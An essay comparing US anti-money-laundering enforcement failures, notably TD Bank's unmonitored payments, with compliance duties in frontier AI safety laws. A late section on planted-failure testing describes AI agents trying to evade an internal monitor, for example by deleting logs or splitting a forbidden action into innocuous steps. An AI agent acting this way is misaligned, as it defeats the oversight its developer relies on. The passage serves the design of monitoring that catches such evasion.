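# What anti-money-laundering enforcement failures teach about compliance rules for AI developers

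## How bank rules and AI rules make firms check themselves

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks to look for criminal money among their customers' payments and report it to the government. In the United States these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended many times. Each bank must maintain an AML programme, meaning the policies, staff, monitoring, training and testing it uses to detect and report suspected laundering. For decades regulators have penalised large banks for paper programmes, whose documents satisfied the rules but whose controls did not work.

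Since 2025 three American states have enacted similar laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the European Union has begun to apply its own. Developers must write down how they will keep their models from causing severe harm, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, pay for an outside audit. In both banking and AI, the government leaves the daily checking to the firm and then checks the firm. Banks have worked this way for half a century, and the failures are well documented.

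### One payment through a bank

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. In *The Forgotten History of Anti-Money Laundering Law*, Moiseienko traces the need to launder money to a tax case. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held in *Sullivan* that criminals had to declare illegal income, which opened the way to Al Capone's prosecution for tax evasion. After that, a gangster with visible wealth had to hide it or explain where it came from. A drug dealer today might deposit cash into bank accounts in small amounts, pass it through several companies and countries, and take it back as a loan or as payment for a building. Most such schemes need a bank at some point.

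American anti-money-laundering rules have accumulated over time, in what Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* calls a largely one-way ratchet. The 1970 Act made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that Congress has never changed. In the 1980s Congress made laundering a separate federal crime, banned splitting deposits to stay under the reporting threshold, and required banks to set up internal controls. Banks had to report suspicious transactions from the early 1990s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Patriot Act added customer due diligence requirements, which banks had long resisted.

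An invented example shows how the duties fit together. A woman opens a business account for a shop that imports floor tiles. The bank checks her identity, finds out who owns the company and asks what the account is for. It uses the answers to build a risk profile, with card takings expected every week and one payment a month to a supplier in Portugal. The account's activity matches this profile for a year. Then the account receives eleven cash deposits of $9,500 in three weeks, totaling $104,500, and sends $100,000 to a trading company in a country the shop has never bought from.

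Transaction monitoring, the software and manual checks that scan payments, should now raise an alert, because the deposits sit just under $10,000 and the transfer does not fit the customer's profile. An investigator then reads the account's history, looks into the recipient and perhaps calls the branch. If there is an ordinary explanation, such as a stock clearance and a new supplier, the investigator records it and closes the alert. Otherwise the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the BSA.

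FinCEN restated the legal test for a SAR in a case against Bank of America, in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). The transactions must add up to at least $5,000, and the bank must know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction serves to disguise that it does;
- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the BSA's reporting or record-keeping rules;
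- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The tile shop's deposits look like evasion, and its transfer has no apparent purpose. The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects the facts. Because the rule includes the words "reason to suspect," a bank can break it even if none of its employees suspected anything, if the facts it had should have made them suspicious.

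The report is the only part of this chain that regularly leaves the bank. If the software has no rule for runs of cash deposits, or the investigators' queue is months long, FinCEN receives nothing and cannot tell whether a control failed or the customer was honest. So the law regulates the bank's internal controls as well as its reports.

### The five parts of a programme, and who enforces them

The BSA and its regulations prescribe five parts for a bank's programme, which practitioners call the five pillars:

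1. policies, procedures and controls that keep the bank in compliance from day to day;
2. independent testing, a check of the programme by people who do not run it;
3. one or more named people who coordinate and monitor daily compliance;
4. continuing training for the staff who need it;
5. customer due diligence in proportion to risk, which covers both the customer's profile and the monitoring of transactions against it.

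The five-part list still applies but may soon shrink. In April 2026 FinCEN and three banking agencies proposed new programme rules that would fold due diligence into the first part (Mondaq, *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*). The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July, and all of these were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). On November 17 FinCEN also proposed to revise the due diligence rule itself. The FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer, welcomed that proposal.

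FinCEN can impose civil penalties on banks and individuals, but it leaves routine examination to the agency that already supervises the bank for other purposes. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* lists four such agencies: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration. The OCC, which like FinCEN is a Treasury bureau, supervises national banks. It examines them regularly and reports on their compliance with the BSA, partly on authority delegated by FinCEN and partly under its own banking law powers, so both agencies can act on the same failure.

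When an agency finds a violation, the case usually ends in a consent order, which the firm negotiates and accepts without a trial. Some of these orders contain no admission, but in the 2026 order against Bank of America, the bank admitted the facts and violations that FinCEN set out, and agreed to pay the penalty and carry out a list of undertakings.

FinCEN's civil penalties are for "willful" violations, a term that covers more than deliberate acts. In civil cases under the BSA, the government need only show reckless disregard, which means carrying on in the face of an obvious risk, or willful blindness, which means taking care not to find out. It does not have to prove that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. Bank of America admitted willfulness only in this sense, as a footnote to the order specifies. A bank can therefore be found to have willfully violated the BSA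 even if nobody wanted to help a launderer and a great many people failed to act. Most of what banking can teach AI regulators comes from cases like this.

### What the AI laws ask for

The main duty in the state laws is to write a safety framework explaining how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, because the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

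The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including security for the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), the use of outside assessors, and risks from using a model inside the company. The developer defines the capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions. A large developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

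An incident report notifies a public authority that something has gone wrong. The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The definition covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this. Reporting deadlines differ by state. California's emergency office (Cal OES) already takes these reports through an online portal, described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

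Independent audits are the newest element, and Illinois was the first state to require them annually (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including a safety and security framework much like the American one.

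| Law | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations; framework duty only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
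| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties where a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025; enforcement and fines from August 2, 2026; models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |

As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are binding. SB 53 names no starting date in its main provisions, but the National Law Review reports that it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York enacted its law in 2025, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced the text and moved the start to January 1, 2027. The state's official code gives the same date in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety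 Measures Act* also takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must register and incident reporting begins, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. For Europe, the timetable in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* matches the amended European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Commission is reviewing the lower European threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

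American AI rules seem to require less in places than a bank's five-part compliance program. A developer's framework corresponds to a bank's policies and controls. The Illinois audit corresponds to independent testing. California and New York require no such audit, though both make developers describe how they use outside assessors. Banks must name a compliance officer, while the frameworks need only describe "internal governance practices". The ten topics include neither staff training nor checks on customers, although a developer could include either among its precautions.

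### When a banking lesson carries over

A bank's failure is worth an AI regulator's attention only if it meets two conditions. The failure must have come from incentives and organisation, which AI developers share with banks, rather than from something specific to money laundering. The AI regime must also contain the part of the banking regime that failed.

In 1945 the US government required banks to report "unusual" transactions under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Moiseienko writes that the reports were of limited use because banks interpreted "unusual" differently, a problem the government recognised. The same failure will occur outside banking wherever a rule depends on a vague term that each firm defines for itself. The AI laws have this weakness because each developer sets its own thresholds for a dangerous capability, so two developers with equally capable models may report quite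 different levels of risk.

Correspondent banking is a harder case, in which an American bank holds an account for a foreign bank and moves money for that bank's customers, whom it has never met. The BSA therefore requires the American bank to look into the foreign bank's business, its home regulator and its record on laundering. When an American bank neglects these checks, the cause is partly organisational, because the account earns fees and the checks cost money, and partly the payment system itself, in which each bank sees only its own part of a transfer. The closest equivalent in AI is a company that resells access to someone else's model, and the state laws contain no express duty to find out who that company's customers are. With no such duty in place, there are no compliance failures to study, but the banking record can inform the debate over whether to create one.

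Even the banking lessons that apply to AI developers are harder to use, because a bank is a channel for its customers' crimes, whereas a developer's own product may be the hazard. Some AI risks do resemble the bank's. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen, the wrongdoer is a customer and the developer is a gatekeeper. But a model can also evade its developer's control before release, with no customer involved. In a suspicious activity report, a bank accuses someone else, and the law shields it from liability for filing. A critical safety incident report may amount to an admission that the developer's own product or controls failed, so the developer is probably more tempted to stay silent or to decide that the event falls just outside the definition.

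Banks and AI developers also have different remedies. A bank can close a suspect's account, or keep it open and monitor it. Moiseienko quotes a British compliance expert who preferred monitoring: "I want criminals to bank with me, so I can report them". A developer can likewise ban or monitor a malicious user, but if the problem is in the model, the developer has to repair, restrict or withdraw its own product.

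The other difference is the number of firms. American supervisors oversee thousands of banks, while only a handful of companies have both trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and earned more than $500 million in a year. An examiner who visits many banks learns how many alerts an ordinary one raises and how many people it employs to clear them, and so can notice a bank that falls short. An AI regulator has almost no peer group for comparison, but it could come to know each developer far better than an examiner knows a small-town bank. The difference is also smaller for the largest banks, which are few and unlike one another. New York has placed its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience supervising banks, and will divide the office's costs among the very few large developers.

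### What enforcement cases can show

Most public knowledge of how AML programmes fail comes from enforcement cases, which are a skewed sample because they include only the failures that somebody caught. The conduct in the Bank of America order ran from at least January 2018 to July 2025. A bank with the same faults that was lucky enough not to be caught would have left no public record, and neither would a bank whose programme worked, because examiners' reports, which cover both sound and unsound banks, normally stay confidential.

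The sample of public orders also changes with enforcement policy. FinCEN (2026) explains that under the April 2026 proposal, if a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could bring certain actions only for the most serious deficiencies in carrying it out. The Federal Reserve's version focuses on "significant or systemic" failures. If the agencies adopt these rules, the orders of the 2030s will mostly describe gross breakdowns, and lesser failures will disappear from the public record even if they continue at banks.

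The agency and the bank's lawyers negotiate the wording of a consent order. The agency wants a clear account of neglect to justify the penalty, while the bank wants to admit as little as will settle the matter, partly with other lawsuits in mind. The resulting order is usually reliable on dates, sums and internal warnings, because both sides have accepted them, but less reliable on causes. Orders also don't include a comparison group of sound banks. An order might record that a bank had thousands of alerts waiting for an investigator, but that backlog would not explain the bank's failure if banks that never faced a penalty had backlogs just as long. The orders are therefore good evidence of how a control can break, but not of how often controls break or which weakness mattered most.

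Success is even harder to observe, which is one reason the effect of AML rules on crime remains in dispute. Some failures are plain, such as the first fifteen years or so of the BSA, which Moiseienko cites because the required reporting was missing altogether. But no obvious data could prove that the system works, since criminals whom the banks have shut out and criminals they have not noticed both leave no record. AI regulators will soon face the same difficulty. From January 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report with anonymised information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first report contains no incidents, developers may have had a safe year, missed what happened, or judged that it did not meet the definition.

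## Choosing a goal that can be measured

A regulator can't tell whether a report of no incidents is good news without knowing what the rules are for. AML law has never had a single agreed purpose, and after half a century nobody can show how much crime it prevents. Legislators writing AI rules can still settle the purpose early and choose measures that fit it.

### What AML is for

Moiseienko finds that AML law aims both to exclude criminals from the legitimate economy and to monitor what they do inside it, and that these aims conflict. If a bank closes a drug dealer's account, it excludes the dealer, but the police lose sight of the money. The rules don't specify which aim takes priority, so the bank decides based on how much commercial risk it is willing to take. Penalties for missed reports lead it to report too much, and the cost of extra checks leads it to drop whole classes of customers.

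Judge and Kashyap list four commonly cited aims: helping the police to detect and prosecute crime, fighting corruption, stopping money from reaching terrorists, and protecting the integrity of the financial system. They suggest that governments develop separate measures for each. A measure that ignores the purpose of the law can make a poor result look like a success. For example, an agency that counted AML convictions would have recorded the 1990s as a success in the United States, but Judge and Kashyap cite work by Tino Cuéllar, then a law professor, who found that a main effect of American AML law in that decade was to lengthen the sentences of low-level drug offenders.

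### Estimates of cost and effect

The most quoted cost figure comes from an annual survey by LexisNexis, whose risk division sells compliance software. LexisNexis estimated that financial crime compliance cost $274 billion worldwide in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. The figure covers more than AML, and banks cannot easily separate AML spending from the rest of their compliance budgets.

In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime pooled earlier studies and estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion to launder through the financial system in 2009, or 2.7 percent of world output. It also estimated that authorities captured about 0.2 percent of such money. The highest estimate of this share that Judge and Kashyap found is 1.1 percent, from a 2016 Europol report. Governments can count what they seize fairly reliably, but the total amount of criminal money is conjecture because criminals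 do not report their income.

In a 2020 paper, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that AML policy has less than a 0.1 percent effect on criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sum recovered. The estimates above give a similar ratio. A capture rate of 0.2 percent on $1.6 trillion is $3.2 billion a year, and the $274 billion compliance cost is roughly 85 times that, although the $1.6 trillion and $274 billion figures are 13 years apart.

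Pol's ratio is a poor guide to whether the policy works, because seizing money is only one of the policy's aims. Judge and Kashyap point out that authorities might seize little because the system is useless or because it frightens criminals away. Seizures could also double for reasons unrelated to banks, such as police searching more houses for cash. The ratio would then improve even though bank compliance had stayed the same.

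There is better evidence that the reports are useful to the police. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed a representative sample of more than 5,000 staff at the six agencies that use the BSA database most. Seventy-two percent said they had used BSA reports in existing investigations from 2015 to 2018, and at every agency a majority said they had used them to start or assist new ones. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, reported in 2023 that more than 83 percent of the investigations it had recommended for prosecution over three years had a main subject with a related BSA filing. This is weaker evidence, because BSA filings include routine reports of large cash transactions, which may not have helped investigators.

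In 2009 the IRS offered reduced penalties to people who disclosed secret offshore accounts, which gave a rare view of evasion the system had missed. More than 100,000 taxpayers came forward under this and related programmes, and paid over $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. That total is a lower bound on the undetected evasion, and the full amount remains unknown.

Judge and Kashyap conclude that the AML regime is clearly better than no rules but falls far short of what it could do. That seems about right, although the evidence that it is better than no rules is mostly that investigators use the data, which doesn't show that crime fell. Moiseienko shares the widespread dissatisfaction with the regime but rejects the idea that governments built it thoughtlessly. He argues that some form of customer checks and reporting was close to inevitable after a long series of scandals,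 and that the lasting fault is the unclear objective.

### Two ratings for one country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international AML standards and sends teams of assessors to rate countries against them. The assessors give two kinds of rating. For technical compliance, they compare a country's laws and institutions with FATF's forty Recommendations. For effectiveness, they rate from high to low how well the country achieves each of eleven outcomes, such as preventing criminals from hiding behind companies.

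A country's technical and effectiveness ratings often differ widely. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still had substantial trouble producing results. A legislature can improve a technical rating by passing a law, but an effectiveness rating also depends on whether supervisors examine firms and prosecutors bring cases.

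The American law on company ownership is an example of how little we can learn from the fact that a statute is in force. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act at the start of 2021 to make companies tell FinCEN who really owns them. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against domestic companies, and in August 2026 FinCEN made their exemption permanent, as Morrison Foerster describes. The Act remains in force, but only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report.

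FATF (2026) evaluated the United States based on a visit in March 2026. It rated the transparency of company ownership "Low" and placed the country in enhanced follow-up, a closer form of monitoring, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a second weakness, that professionals outside finance are lightly regulated. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports an overall finding that the country falls short against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation.

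FATF had pointed to the same two gaps in 2016, when it otherwise called the American system "well developed and robust", and they were still open ten years later. The assessors' methods are also open to question. Judge and Kashyap note that the 2016 team praised law enforcement partly on the number of AML charges brought, which measures activity, and that many assessors come from the AML field. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that gives heavy weight to hidden ownership, ranked the United States first in the world for financial secrecy in 2022. An effectiveness rating is therefore an informed judgement that depends on the outcomes the assessors chose, not a measurement of crime prevented.

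### What "effective" means in the American proposal

American regulators have been trying since 2020 to judge banks by effectiveness instead of paperwork. That year FinCEN asked the public whether to define an effective programme by three tests, one of which was whether the programme gives the authorities highly useful information. That test would have depended on something outside the bank, namely how useful the authorities found its information. In 2024 FinCEN proposed a rule requiring "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed" programmes, and several commenters asked what those words meant.

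FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the proposal from April, replaces that attempt and would define a programme as effective if the bank properly establishes it and maintains it by carrying it out "in all material respects". Producing useful reports is still a stated purpose of the reform but is not part of the test. FinCEN reasons that no bank can detect every illicit payment, so a programme can be effective without doing so. In practice, "effective" would describe how the bank behaves, whether or not that behaviour reduces crime.

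The argument for the proposal is that if examiners punish every gap in a file, banks will assign staff to paperwork. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and FinCEN wants banks to move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, supports judging a programme's design and its operation separately.

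FinCEN says the rule would not permit programmes that exist only on paper. In its example, a bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high risk, but the bank keeps treating those customers as low risk. That programme would not count as reasonably designed. FinCEN also lists signs that a programme is failing in practice, including warnings that staff consistently ignore and monitoring systems that miss material volumes of transactions.

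Critics fear that the higher bar for enforcement against banks that have established a programme will protect the banks that most need attention. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, argues that banks usually miss corrupt money for operational reasons: staff ignore red flags, close alerts too quickly or rely on outdated risk ratings. It also warns that a bank can cut its alerts either by improving its software or by making it less sensitive. The group wants FinCEN to state that a fall in reports or alerts does not by itself show that a programme has become more effective.

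The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, supports the shift towards effectiveness, but argues in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) that a sanctioned company or a drug cartel needs only one gap at one bank to move money. FDD cites an alleged Chinese network that moved $92 million through North Carolina branches of three large banks between 2022 and 2024. A standard aimed at "significant or systemic" failures might not cover a weakness that small.

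A paper published by the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, objects from the other side, arguing that "effective" may replace clear benchmarks with a subjective inquiry and so widen regulators' discretion (WLF, 2026). Both objections can be true of the same text, because an agency can describe almost any serious lapse as systemic if it wants to act, or wait if it does not. The main danger is probably delay, because examiners would have to let a weakness grow until they could prove it was significant.

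FinCEN had not issued a final rule by early December 2026.

### Why rare disasters leave little to count

Like banking regulators, AI regulators face a choice between measuring activity, such as whether a developer publishes a framework, runs tests or trains staff, and measuring outcomes, meaning how much harm occurs. In banking, the number of suspicious activity reports is a measure of activity. It has risen steeply, which could reflect better detection or banks filing more reports to protect themselves.

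Outcome measures work well for common harms. A city that changes its speed limits, for example, can compare road deaths before and after. But the AI laws mainly target events that may never have happened, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. Suppose, for illustration, that a new law cuts the yearly chance of such a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. That is a large benefit, but ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of it. The probability of such a decade is about 82 percent without the law (0.98^10) and 90 percent with it, so it is only 1.1 times as likely if the law works. It would take nearly 300 disaster-free years for that ratio to reach 20.

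The technology also changes too quickly for a long record to accumulate. A safe year with one generation of models is weak evidence that the next, more capable generation will be safe.

### Counting the failures that a control catches

Intermediate measures, which fall between measures of activity and measures of outcome, test whether a control works on cases where the right answer is already known. For example, an AI developer can plant failures and measure the share that a control detects.

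A hypothetical developer uses AI agents internally to write and run software. In its safety framework, it promises to run a monitor, a program that reads the agents' actions and alerts a person when an agent tries to get round its restrictions. An outside tester prepares 200 records of agents trying to do this and mixes them with the ordinary records without telling the team that runs the monitor. An attempt counts as caught only if a person with authority to act receives the alert within a day. The team catches 168 of the 200, or 84 percent. With a sample of that size, the true catch rate for attempts of this kind is probably between 78 and 88 percent.

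The catch rate for each type of failure matters more than the average. Suppose 120 of the planted failures were crude, such as an agent deleting a log, and the team caught 118 of them. The other 80 were subtle, such as an agent splitting a forbidden action into harmless-looking steps, and the team caught 50. A developer could raise its score next year by asking for more crude cases, so the tester has to choose the mix and report the results for each type.

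The planted cases also make it possible to estimate the total number of genuine attempts, the denominator missing from estimates of laundered money. If the monitor caught 21 genuine attempts in the same three months, a detection rate of 84 percent implies about 25 attempts in all, four of them missed. If the genuine attempts were as subtle as the harder planted ones, the total would be nearer 34, with 13 missed. Both estimates assume that real failures resemble the planted ones. People can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, so a high score is evidence only about known dangers.

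The tester should also report how many ordinary records the monitor flagged, because a monitor that raises an alert on every record would catch all 200 planted failures but give staff too many false alarms to handle.

California's SB 53 holds developers to their published frameworks, so a measure of this kind could become binding. A developer could commit in its framework to having outside testers plant failures twice a year and to acting whenever the detection rate falls below 90 percent. The state could then check whether the developer kept that commitment.

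### When a process rule is enough

Some useful precautions will never produce a score of this kind, but they are still worth keeping. A regulator that refused to act without outcome data would have to wait for the disaster it was set up to prevent. A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights may prevent thefts, though nobody will ever be able to count them. The rule is worth having because it is easy to see how it works, it takes little effort, and an inspector can check the approval records. If something goes wrong, the records also help investigators find out how.

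This argument is much weaker for activities that have no clear link to a harm. A longer framework or more tests may not make anyone safer. In banking, duties have piled up, and nobody can prove that any of them is useless. Judge and Kashyap propose periodic reviews of the whole system, with reviewers who include people less involved in it, to check whether the accumulated rules still work together. Legislators writing AI rules could make such reviews easier by stating which harm each duty should prevent and how.

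## Writing a programme that covers what the firm does

Once a legislature has decided which harm a duty should prevent, each firm has to write a programme that covers the activities where that harm could arise. For about a decade, TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, ran a programme that did not cover most of its business. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the BSA's programme and cash-reporting rules and to launder money, and its American parent company pleaded guilty to related charges. Both admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. FinCEN issued a parallel order with further findings, which the bank neither admitted nor denied.

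### What TD Bank left unmonitored

The OCC and FinCEN had already fined TD a combined $37.5 million in September 2013 for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity on time. The activity was linked to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. The bank's software had raised numerous alerts, and FinCEN blamed the failure partly on poor training. The OCC also told the bank to write procedures for adding monitoring rules when products or criminal methods changed.

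Banks call these rules scenarios. One scenario might raise an alert when a business deposits an unusual amount of cash in a week. TD installed its system in 2008 with some of the vendor's standard scenarios. FinCEN says the bank added a dozen more between 2013 and 2015, on matters such as terrorist financing, but TD admitted to the Justice Department that it added none from at least 2014 until late 2022. The accounts conflict on 2014 and 2015, but in both the system barely changed for about seven years after that. Over the same period TD removed at least nine scenarios. In 2020 its internal auditors found that it still had no procedure for adding new ones, seven years after the OCC had raised the problem.

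From about 2011, TD's software did not screen domestic automated clearing house (ACH) payments (the electronic transfers that carry wages and household bills), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024, about 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion went unscreened, 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, which carries the Justice Department's announcement, puts the 92 percent next to the $18.3 trillion, so a reader could mistake it for the share of value. Dividing the totals gives an average of roughly $1,250 for an unscreened transaction and $5,000 for a screened one.

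Much of the unscreened money was surely wages and electricity bills, which a bank may have good reason to screen lightly, but TD never did the analysis to justify leaving them out. In 2012 it raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to medium, largely because nobody was monitoring them, and an executive then rejected a staff proposal to start. When a regulator later found the gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated these payments low risk, but it could find no documents to support this.

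Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD. In one of them, shell companies posing as dealers in gold, diamonds and jewellery deposited over $122 million in cash into a single account from 2021. TD had switched off its monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses in 2011 to recalibrate it, and did not switch it back on until late 2022. The account raised no automated alerts, though the old scenario would have raised about 161 during the first 13 months. The companies then sent about $120 million to their other TD accounts by internal transfer, which the bank did not screen either. TD filed a suspicious activity report only after law enforcement contacted it.

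### How a level budget kept the gaps open

TD's parent group expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, which managers called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on American AML work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although its profits rose about 26 percent over that time. FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers. In 2019 the group's chief AML officer wrote to the executive in charge of the budget about the bank's "historical underspend", but the budget then stayed essentially flat. In their self-assessments, that officer and the head of the American programme both listed working within the flat budget as an achievement.

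A flat budget narrows coverage because every alert takes an investigator's time. By 2018 TD had more than 70,000 alerts waiting, and a new scenario would have added more. When staff reviewed the scenarios for high-risk countries, management approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could therefore remove countries that had become safer but not add countries that had become more dangerous. For scenarios covering cash machines, adding every high-risk country would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250 percent.

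The bank also postponed repairs to the software. TD froze its scenarios while it waited for an upgrade that was due in October 2017 but finished in December 2019. It then decided to change vendors and froze them again. In late 2021, AML managers described new scenarios for the old system as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required. The new system began operating, in stages, only in August 2024.

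The chief AML officer blamed old technology for the lack of new scenarios. FinCEN blamed underinvestment and piecemeal planning, which is more convincing because TD had also failed to put effective manual checks in place while it waited. Jonathan Rusch, writing for NYU's programme on corporate compliance, accepts that compliance budgets will vary from year to year, but says that leaders may not make decisions that systematically starve the function over time. TD's budget stayed flat while its assets, payments and alerts grew, which is stronger evidence of neglect than one flat year would have been. The OCC drew the same link between growth and neglect in its *Consent Order* (2024), writing that TD had "pursued growth" without ensuring that it had an adequate programme.

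### Policies, an officer and auditors

The Justice Department acknowledged that parts of TD's programme "appeared adequate on paper". The bank had the written policies, qualified BSA officer and internal audit team that the law requires, but none of them closed the gap.

TD's policies did not require anyone to compare the bank's products with its monitoring. Under a 2017 draft procedure, a new monitoring scenario might be necessary where the existing ones did not cover a risk, but TD never finalised the procedure.

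The BSA officer was responsible for compliance in the United States but did not control the software. The manager who ran it reported to the group's chief AML officer. The BSA officer regarded technology as somebody else's responsibility and left subordinates to approve the yearly assessments of what the system covered. The 2017 assessment correctly stated that there was "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic payments. Later assessments listed ACH as covered because the system screened the small share of ACH payments that were international. Nobody traced each type of payment through the software to check whether it was monitored.

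TD's auditors found faults, including an outdated list of high-risk countries and scenario reviews that were years overdue. But according to FinCEN, they did not properly test the coverage assessments. In reviewing the bank's risk assessment process, they checked only whether controls existed, not whether staff used them as intended.

TD's screening of Zelle, a service for sending money from one person to another, is the clearest case of a control that existed but had almost no effect. TD offered Zelle from April 2017 and began to screen it in 2020, by adding it to two scenarios written for wire transfers. These flagged customers who received more than $10,000, or sent more than $9,000, within five days. Zelle limited a personal customer to $10,000 over thirty days, so hardly anyone could set off an alert. TD's managers still told the OCC in 2021 that they were doing "scenario based monitoring"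 of Zelle. TD's personal customers moved more than $75 billion through the service, almost all without effective monitoring.

### The coverage arithmetic

Suppose a bank screens 8 percent of its transactions and its investigators handle 95 percent of the resulting alerts well. The share of transactions under an effective check is at most 0.08 × 0.95, or 7.6 percent. If the investigators handled every alert well, it would rise to 8 percent. If the bank instead doubled its coverage to 16 percent and the overworked investigators handled only 80 percent of alerts well, the share would rise to 12.8 percent. A manager who watched only the handling rate would see the first change as progress and the second as a decline.

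Scenarios also miss some of the suspicious payments they screen. If they raise an alert for 60 percent of them, the bank properly deals with about 4.6 percent of all suspicious payments (0.08 × 0.60 × 0.95). For Zelle, the share of screened suspicious payments that raised an alert was close to zero.

This calculation assumes that suspicious payments are spread evenly. If the bank had screened its riskiest 8 percent of payments, and those included half of all suspicious payments, the result would be 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.95, or 28.5 percent. The result could also be lower than 4.6 percent, because criminals look for gaps. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest of the three networks, tried many banks and chose TD for most of the money because he found its rules by far the most permissive. A bank can find out which case applies by having investigators read a random sample of the payments it does not screen.

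Quality figures from inside the monitored part cannot reveal any of this, and they can improve when a bank makes the problem worse. Early in the period, TD adjusted its scenarios based mainly on the share of alerts that led to a suspicious activity report. That rate improves when a bank deletes a scenario that produces many alerts and few reports, even if some of those reports mattered. A bank can check for suspicious payments that a scenario missed by looking just below its threshold. From 2018 to 2022, TD did this for one of its roughly 40 scenarios. In 2020 its internal reports moved the investigators' backlog to "green", in a period when more than nine-tenths of transactions never entered the queue.

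### What a safety framework must contain

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI policy, sets out the ten topics on which a large developer must describe its approach:

- deciding what is dangerous: which outside standards it uses, and which capability thresholds it sets and how it tests for them;
- acting on the results: precautions, reviews before a model's release or extensive internal use, outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and the response to critical safety incidents;
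- keeping the framework working: when it will update the document and what counts as a substantially modified model, internal governance, and risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight.

The developer may change the framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

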